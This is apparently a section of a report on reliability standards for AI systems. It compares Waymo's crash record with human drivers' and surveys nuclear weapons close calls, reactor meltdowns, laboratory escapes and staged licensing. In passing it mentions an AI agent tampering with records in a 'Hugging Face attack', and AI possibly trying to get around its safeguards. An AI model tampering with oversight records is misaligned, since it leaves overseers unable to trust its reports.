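The error rate per decision also depends on how many decisions drivers are assumed to make. For the same driving, one decision per mile gives one fatal error in 100 million decisions, and 10,000 per mile gives one in a trillion. The result also depends on which failures are counted. Vance compared about 500 accidental gun deaths a year with 10 billion rounds of ammunition, which makes shooting look very safe, but a reader pointed out that this leaves out suicides and homicides. Vance replied that intentional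 murder is more like misalignment, meaning an AI system with the wrong aims, than like error. That distinction is fair, but a licensing authority has to worry about both kinds of failure.

Human drivers also get a lot of help from engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and cars that make crashes easier to avoid and to survive. A self-driving car can use most of this help, since it drives on the same roads. That mostly answers a reader who sided with Vance and argued that it doesn't matter where people's reliability comes from if machines can't use the same supports.

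Drivers also choose how fast they go. Another LessWrong post, *Humans can drive cars*, concludes that people can drive "but only just barely", and a commenter suggests that they drive as fast as their skill allows. If so, a self-driving car could have a lower death rate than human drivers partly by keeping to the speed limit.

The average of one death per 100 million miles includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a sober and attentive driver does much better. Some readers wanted machines to meet that higher standard. Others answered that the important question is which drivers the machines replace. Taxi drivers are probably sober, so replacing them would save fewer lives than replacing average drivers. Cheap robotaxis might also persuade drunk people to ride instead of driving, which would save more lives.

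Vance's method would exaggerate a self-driving car's reliability as much as it does a person's. Waymo's figures to June 2026 work out at three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. At 100 decisions per mile, that is one in about 9 billion decisions, so 99.99999999% of decisions would again be free of such a crash. By Waymo's estimate, average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, or one in 470 million decisions, which gives 99.9999998%. Both percentages look nearly perfect, although the human drivers would have had 19 times as many crashes. Crashes per mile show the difference clearly and don't require a guess about how many decisions a driver makes.

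### Waymo's figures

Waymo's driverless cars drove those 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis that compared their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Average human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
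|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The totals in the top three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

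Waymo's researchers designed the method and have described it in peer-reviewed papers. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal road safety agency, and the company offers the data for download so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo counts the mileage itself.

For human drivers, the researchers divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles, only the counties where Waymo operates and only the kinds of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because two human drivers who hit each other have each had a crash. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi with the lower number would make it look worse than it is.

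Waymo's researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and they raise the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The researchers don't adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

They also adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is

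0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

A robotaxi crash rate of 1.2 injury crashes per million miles would be 75% below this benchmark, but only 57% below the city average. The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because Waymo's researchers lack hourly figures for how far people drive. It also can't show how the cars would perform in snow, since these cities get hardly any.

### What other studies found

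*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of Waymo's peer-reviewed studies. One covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement at intersections.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different measure, liability claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

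The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used written accounts of incidents involving several companies' self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where a person was driving. Of the remaining 736 incidents, only 22% seemed worth reporting.

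Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Only in Austin was their crash rate higher than that of human drivers, by 3%, but Waymo had just two reportable crashes there. The judgements about which crashes people would report were subjective, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

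The two benchmarks give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts its cars use most. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends on which one is used. It is 76% on the IIHS benchmark and 90% on Waymo's own.

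Some of the advantage in injury crashes comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Remote staff advise the cars in unusual situations, so the figures reflect the combined performance of cars and staff. The San Francisco power cut showed what can happen when the staff fall behind.

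### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS figures, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways, so average drivers would have been involved in only about six over the distance Waymo has covered.

Waymo's three serious crashes may or may not include fatal ones. If all three were fatal, Waymo would have had half the expected number of fatal crashes, but drivers of average safety would do that well by luck about 15% of the time. If none were fatal, the chance of average drivers doing that well would be about one in 400. Waymo's total mileage is also close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. However, their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of its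 software.

The reduction for Waymo's cars is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which is some indirect evidence that they do not have fewer accidents overall but more fatal ones. There were only three serious crashes, though, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage reduction in serious injuries.

### Other companies' cars

Nobody can do the same calculation for most of Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage. The clearest comparison is with Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared both companies with human ride-hailing drivers in the city. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had many more. Cruise had driven less than a million miles without a driver. It also had to report scrapes that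 human drivers might ignore, although Waymo had to report them too.

Cruise closed its robotaxi programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber's programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tesla's driving system still needs a fully attentive person at the wheel, as PJ Media points out, so its safety record depends partly on the customers supervising it.

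An authority that had approved self-driving cars as a class in 2023, on the strength of Waymo's results, would have approved Cruise as well.

### The flooded-road recall

Injury rates can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city earlier that month, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

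Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. It also gave all the cars an interim update. In mid-May it was still working on a full remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

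SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that the fault may have come from Waymo overcompensating for a problem in earlier versions, which sometimes stopped in traffic because of small puddles. Federal investigators were also looking into a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries, and into reports that the cars didn't stop properly for school buses.

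The car that the creek carried away was empty, so the accident did not add to the injury count, but a passenger might have been hurt. Self-driving cars can have a low injury rate over millions of mostly dry miles and still respond dangerously to floods.

More recalls followed in 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so a passenger whose route includes a freeway is relying on a record from city streets.

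### Whether people apply a double standard

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) thinks that people judge self-driving cars unfairly. He contrasts the coverage of the San Francisco power cut, in which he says no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, with the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, a well-documented illusion that he partly blames because it leads them to compare the car with an idealised version of themselves. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association made a similar complaint about people expecting self-driving cars to be flawless.

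In reply, a book quoted by Schneier compares road trials with drug trials, arguing that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier's readers answered that drug trials work roughly this way. Patients do die in them, and doctors stop a trial if patients on the new drug do worse than those without it. The readers are right about that comparison, but pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

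Teoh and colleagues argue that having fewer crashes than people doesn't by itself make a car safe. The human average includes drunk drivers, and a regulator could reasonably ask for something closer to how well a careful person can drive. A stricter standard also makes sense for a new system with no record, or for one whose copies could all fail together. It is harder to justify on streets where the cars have already driven tens of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause.

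### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their use will lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they estimated that the earlier start would prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored.

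A car that is even slightly safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day. Waiting could save more lives only if an early start caused lasting damage, such as a public backlash that delayed safer cars later. This is plausible, since Uber and Cruise each lost their self-driving programme after one notorious crash.

A bigger problem is that it is hard to know whether a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show even a 20% lower death rate, so a regulator who applied the 10% rule to deaths would be largely guessing. If the guess were wrong and the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, introducing them early would cause more deaths.

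This matters less for Waymo because the measured difference is so large. Waymo reports that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and 0.2 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. If those rates held, delaying 100 million miles of robotaxi driving would mean about 310 more crashes with injuries and 20 more with serious injuries or deaths. The increase would be smaller if the robotaxi rides replaced trips by bus or with careful taxi drivers.

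Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel the safety benefit by increasing traffic. By Waymo's figures, though, injury crashes would rise only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving.

It is less certain whether the rates would hold. Americans drive 271 million miles in about 45 minutes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies, and David Harkey, the president of their institute, called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The evidence supports adding cities while counting crashes in each one. It does not support keeping Waymo off the streets where it has done well, and it gives little support to a general permission for self-driving cars.

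### What carries over to AI agents

Waymo's record shows that an AI system can match ordinary people at dangerous work. People have reason to trust these cars because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on a limited set of streets, where a mile driven by a machine is roughly comparable to one driven by a person and injuries are fairly easy to count. The licence argument is meant to justify trust without this kind of evidence.

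AI agents that do office work or write software have no unit of work comparable to the mile. Refunding an order and reorganising a database might each count as one task, but mistakes in them do very different amounts of harm. Human mistakes in such work usually aren't well counted either. Vance tried to estimate how often McDonald's employees say something racist to a customer. She started from 70 million customers a day and about one news story a year, guessed that 10% of incidents make the news, and arrived at one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in 1,000 makes the news, the rate is one per 25 million. People don't file police reports about these incidents, so nobody knows which estimate is closer.

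Companies can recreate some of the conditions that made Waymo's record informative. When Vance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, the language model was not allowed to generate text, and people approved every line of dialogue beforehand. This limited what the system could say, much as a map limits where a robotaxi can go. An insurer could give an agent one kind of claim, count the agent's wrong payments, and compare them with employees' mistakes on similar claims. After enough claims, the insurer would have good reason to trust the agent with that work, but not with the rest of the company's accounts.

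The insurer would also have to keep its records out of the agent's reach, given the tampering in the Hugging Face attack. Crash records are harder to tamper with because police, insurance companies and injured people keep them.

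## How people have managed nuclear weapons, reactors and dangerous pathogens

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers because road injuries are common. Disasters with nuclear weapons, reactors and laboratory germs are much rarer. Decades of handling all three have produced a few accidents and a larger number of near misses. Whether this record sets a high or low standard for AI systems depends largely on how we interpret the near misses.

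### Three nuclear close calls

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Normally, a person had to act before a bomb began to arm itself. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which draws on an engineering report of the time, explains that the break-up pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence in both bombs. The first bomb landed almost intact, and only an arming switch still set to "safe" kept it from exploding. The second fell without a working parachute, so its main battery never came on. The impact with the ground turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

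In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident. Bateman writes in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* that Jones found two of the four safeguards did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall. Connecticut Public (2013) quotes Jones's conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. The same switch had failed in other incidents.

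In August 1958, more than two years before the Goldsboro crash, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the chance of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". In 1959 the general in charge of the bombers called the chance extremely remote, partly because no one was allowed to handle the weapons alone. That rule protects against one person's mistake or malice, but at Goldsboro the crash itself caused what would otherwise have required a person's action.

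On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The false data lasted three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way.

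Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it during another false alarm in June 1980.

The third case happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commander that the alarm was false. He later said in an interview that he had been far from certain (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He knew that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. The satellite had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of a missile.

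It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the same interviewer that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Petrov judged correctly, but he was one of several safeguards.

### How complete the nuclear record is

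*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Four of them happened around the Cuban missile crisis, in October and November 1962. The list includes the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 but leaves out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. Lewis and Aghlani, who both worked on that list, later gave a total of 12 in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

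Governments keep much of the evidence secret, and Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small share of the total. Little is publicly known about China or North Korea. Even in the United States, two senators who investigated the alarms of 1980 learned that NORAD had kept no records of false messages caused by faulty equipment. Its staff guessed there were two or three a year.

There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and this record is more reliable because such an explosion is hard to hide. After the accidents of the 1960s, American officials set a limit of one accidental detonation in a million years for the whole arsenal. But by the rule of three, eighty years without one supports an upper bound of only about 4% a year, which is far too high to show that the limit has been met.

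In the mid-1970s, safety reviewers could not work out how likely some nuclear weapons were to detonate in an accident. Senior officials decided that because no bomb had gone off by accident, they had time to do more studies and make improvements gradually. After the Challenger accident, Feynman criticised the same faith in past success.

### Reactors and the rate that analysts predicted

Reactors allow a fairer test, because analysts predicted a failure rate and the industry has since run long enough to check it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island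 in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

If the predicted rate were right and the meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by knocking out the power that cooled the reactors. If those three count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The study also covered only American plants, which have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, that would happen about a fifth of the time, so the American record alone does not refute the prediction.

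Worldwide, one core has melted for every 4,000 reactor-years, or about one a decade with 400 reactors running. The rate would be higher if it included partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. The prediction was therefore probably too optimistic, but by a factor of several rather than thousands.

This record is nearly complete for large accidents at power stations. The Soviet government said nothing at first about Chernobyl, but workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout within two days. Accidents at military sites were easier to hide. A waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in 1957, and the authorities did not acknowledge it for three decades.

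### Escapes from laboratories

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, and investigators never agreed on how it had reached her. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. For over a decade, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory, and one person died.

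Published counts are much larger than this short list. Robert Pike's *Laboratory-Associated Infections* (1976) collected 3,921 cases. Blacksell and colleagues, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found reports of 16 escapes and 309 infected people, eight of whom died. The two totals are not evidence that the rate fell, because the researchers collected cases differently and nobody knows how many hours of laboratory work either total covers.

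The record of laboratory infections is the least complete of the three. No worldwide system requires laboratories to report infections, and a worker with a mild fever may never find out where it came from. The biggest possible cases are also the least certain. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Researchers and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident did more harm than everything else in the record.

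### What people trusted

None of these fields relied on one person who had passed a test. Nuclear bombs had locks, switches and codes, and at least two people had to be present when anyone handled one. Reactor operators need individual licences, but they work in teams, and reactors have several cooling systems and, in most designs, a containment building. At Three Mile Island, licensed operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core partly melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs use sealed cabinets, airlocks and filtered air, so that a careless mistake does not necessarily infect anyone.

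The closest thing to a licence in nuclear weapons work is the US Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. Before anyone can work with the weapons, a commander reviews their background, medical history and service record. Afterwards, supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report problems such as heavy drinking, debt or depression, and the commander can remove someone at any time. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the programme, found that it removed a few per cent of its members each year in the 1970s and 1980s, often for abusing alcohol or drugs.

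All of those people had passed the initial screening. If 3% of a force becomes unfit in a year, the entry test alone would leave 3,000 unfit people among 100,000. A two-person rule greatly reduces the danger, because if partners become unfit independently, both will be unfit in only about one pair in 1,100.

But both partners may have the same problem. Chatham House cites a 2014 report that the US Air Force had suspended 34 missile launch officers for cheating on proficiency tests, even though the workforce was carefully screened. Chatham House also warns that harsh inspections and punishments can make staff hide mistakes.

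### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open but a light on the control panel showed only that it had received a signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water. Perrow thought that adding safety devices might not help, since each device adds more ways for parts to interact.

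A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and aircraft carriers. Carrier crews land jets about a minute apart on a short, crowded deck, and anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe constant training, overlapping checks and senior officers who let junior specialists overrule them when the specialists know more.

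The false alarms of June 1980 give some support to each side. NORAD kept its lines to other command posts open by sending a continuous message that normally reported zero incoming missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The bomber command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, points out that engineers designed the message to check the lines, but it gave the system a new way to fail. This failure is close to what Perrow predicted.

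Hart and Goldwater (1980), the senators who investigated, took a more hopeful view in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They report that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Staff also had plenty of practice with doubtful signals. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went on to the next level, and none reached the conference that brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the staff did their jobs properly when the machines failed.

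The timeline is less reassuring. NORAD told the bomber command within about three minutes that it had detected nothing, but the alert lasted for 33 minutes. During that time, an officer raised the incident to a higher level, although everyone already believed the warning was false, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. When NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June, the bomber crews started their engines again.

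Scott Sagan, a political scientist, used cases like these to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and sided with Perrow. He argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the system had deeper faults. Events after the 1979 alarm partly support his view. An official memo published by the National Security Archive claimed that, because of new rules for the test computer, the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". That may have been true of the same mistake, especially after NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, expected the centre to prevent that mistake (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). But within seven months of the 1979 alarm, a different fault had caused more false alarms, and in 1985 the GAO testified that false events had still not stopped.

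The dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents, because Perrow expects accidents to be inevitable but possibly very rare, and the Berkeley group never claimed that good organisations have none. It is more useful to compare how people in these jobs learn. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon finds out about a bad habit. Missile warning staff regularly practise rejecting false alarms, but they have never had to recognise a real attack, so nobody knows how well they would do it.

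### What survival can prove

General George Butler, who took command of America's nuclear bombers and missiles in 1991, said the world had escaped the Cold War through "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention". Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that he suspected divine intervention had contributed the most. There is a statistical reason to worry that luck played a large part. Nobody would be here to record a disaster that killed everyone, so historians will always find that none has happened, however likely one was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the *anthropic shadow*.

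If 1,000 planets each had a 0.1% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 each had a 2% risk, about 923 of the first group and 199 of the second would still have inhabitants after 80 years. Historians on all the surviving planets, including the 199 with the higher risk, could truthfully write that no such war had happened there, so that record doesn't prove the risk is tiny.

Philosophers disagree about how much a clean record should change her mind. On one view, she was certain to find a clean record if she existed at all, so it gives her no reason to favour either kind of planet. On another, hers is probably the safer kind because 82% of surviving planets are. The second view fits ordinary reasoning better, but it still leaves an 18% chance that her planet is the more dangerous kind, where the risk is twenty times higher.

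The effect is much weaker for disasters that leave many survivors. If the first Goldsboro bomb had exploded, people in other states would have recorded it, and people would also be left to record meltdowns and most laboratory escapes. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but billions of others would remember it. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore real evidence, though the record is short.

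Near misses are also free of this problem, since by definition people survive them. They can help show how much of the good record was luck. If each of the 13 cases on the Chatham House list had carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would have been about 25%. At 1% each, it would have been 88%. Statistically, the absence of nuclear use in 13 cases rules out only an average risk above about 21% per case.

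To narrow this range, researchers have to judge how close each case came to war, and they disagree. Dvorkin thought the danger in 1983 was small, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to war in 1980. Lewis and colleagues believe the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes saved it by disobeying their instructions. Several cases also belong to the same crisis, so they are not independent. Near misses are better evidence than survival alone, but they still leave a wide range of possible risks.

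### The record in arguments about AI

People use this record to argue both for and against giving AI systems dangerous work. It better supports adding a tested AI system to an arrangement that can catch its mistakes than letting the system replace that arrangement. Some argue that human control has been so shaky that a machine could hardly do worse, but this assumes that people were the weak part. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, machines raised the false alarms, and people rejected them with the help of separate sensors. At Goldsboro, a simple switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

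Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee much either. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* notes that staff took a screen of random numbers seriously even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. They might have found a detailed assessment from a sophisticated AI system harder to dismiss. Calling NORAD would have helped little if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew it had flaws and he had a better source to check it against.

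The restrictive argument is that people have barely coped with dangers that are slower and simpler than advanced AI. A bomb does not copy itself or try to get around its locks, and a reactor usually takes hours to melt. If these have produced so many close calls, society should not expect to control something harder to manage. This argument assumes that near misses show people barely coping, but some may show safeguards working as intended. It also assumes that AI will be harder to manage in the ways that matter. Nuclear dangers can also be fast, as a president might have had only three to seven minutes to respond to a warning. And developers can test an AI system millions of times before use, which nobody could do with a nuclear crisis.

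The standard an AI system would have to meet therefore differs by field. Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon by accident, so a single accidental detonation by an AI system would be worse than the whole human record. The reactor record provides a measurable standard, which newer designs are supposed to beat. The laboratory record is too poor to provide any standard, and an AI system that ran experiments with dangerous germs could match it on paper because so many human accidents go unreported.

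## Granting trust in stages

People who handle nuclear weapons stay under review after they qualify, and new drivers get their privileges a few at a time. Several proposals for AI follow the same idea. An authority would permit a small amount of work under close supervision and widen the permission only if the results were good. No single test would then have to justify as much as in the licence argument, but someone would still have to judge what good results at one stage show about the next.

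### Whether easy driving prepares a car for hard driving

Sivak and Schoettle wanted self-driving cars to take a licensing test, but they thought the reasoning behind graduated licensing didn't apply to these cars. A teenager who drives by day for six months becomes a better driver, which helps when she starts to drive at night. A self-driving car needs sensors that work in low light, and driving by day doesn't improve its sensors. A computer also doesn't get distracted in its first mile, as a beginner with a phone would. In their view, a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and experience in other situations won't change that.

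If a manufacturer was confident in its car except in darkness and snow, the car could, as an exception, take a test for all other conditions and receive a provisional licence. Once the manufacturer had better sensors or software, the updated car could try for a full licence.

The argument is convincing for hardware but less so for software that learns from a whole fleet. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how self-driving cars improved this way. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. Easy driving helped prepare the cars for harder driving, but only through new versions of the software. The process took over two decades because safety limited how much the driving could increase in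 each round.

A fleet also meets rare events far more often than a person. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once a century. Waymo's cars should have met it about 270 times in the 271 million miles they had driven by June 2026. But cars that stay out of snow collect no recordings of it, so someone has to test them in snow under supervision before an authority can sensibly approve them for it.

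A restricted licence gives a teenager practice, but a restricted stage for an AI system mainly provides evidence for the authority and data for the developer. Any improvement to the system produces a new version that needs testing.

### An exam built for machines

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This is plausible, since most adults have taken a driving test and few have read a safety standard. But a reassuring exam does harm if unsafe cars can pass it, so it has to cover the ways machines fail.

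The examiner in such an exam would also have to decide what counts as good driving. When one of Google's early cars first entered a roundabout, it kept circling, presumably because other drivers were too aggressive. By 2015 developers were making their cars drive more like humans by letting them cut corners and cross double yellow lines. Sivak and Schoettle asked whether a car should pass the exam by obeying the law or by breaking it.

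*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, by University of Michigan researchers, describes a Driver Licensing Test that judges cars mainly by whether they crash. Its 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving they studied. To set the difficulty when another car cuts in, the researchers compared how hard the tested car would need to brake with how hard people had braked in 11,701 cut-ins recorded in real traffic. In the high-risk cases, the car must brake harder than about 99% of those drivers did. Each case runs three times. A car fails a scenario if it collides even once, and it must pass every scenario to pass the test.

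The researchers ran the test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, free driving software popular in research. The software passed six of the 14 scenarios, and seven of the results show how uneven its performance was.

| Scenario | Cases passed | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 7 | 26 |
| Another car cutting in | 32 | 14 |
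| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 0 | 51 |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another car joining the roundabout | 19 | 55 |

An examiner whose route included only pedestrians on crosswalks would have seen nothing wrong. In one failed case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres ahead, which the researchers classed as low-risk, but the software braked late and too gently.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. The car drives laps of a simulated town in which dangerous situations are much more common than on real roads, and the researchers then correct for this. If a situation has probability p in real traffic and q in the simulator, a crash in that situation counts as

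p / q

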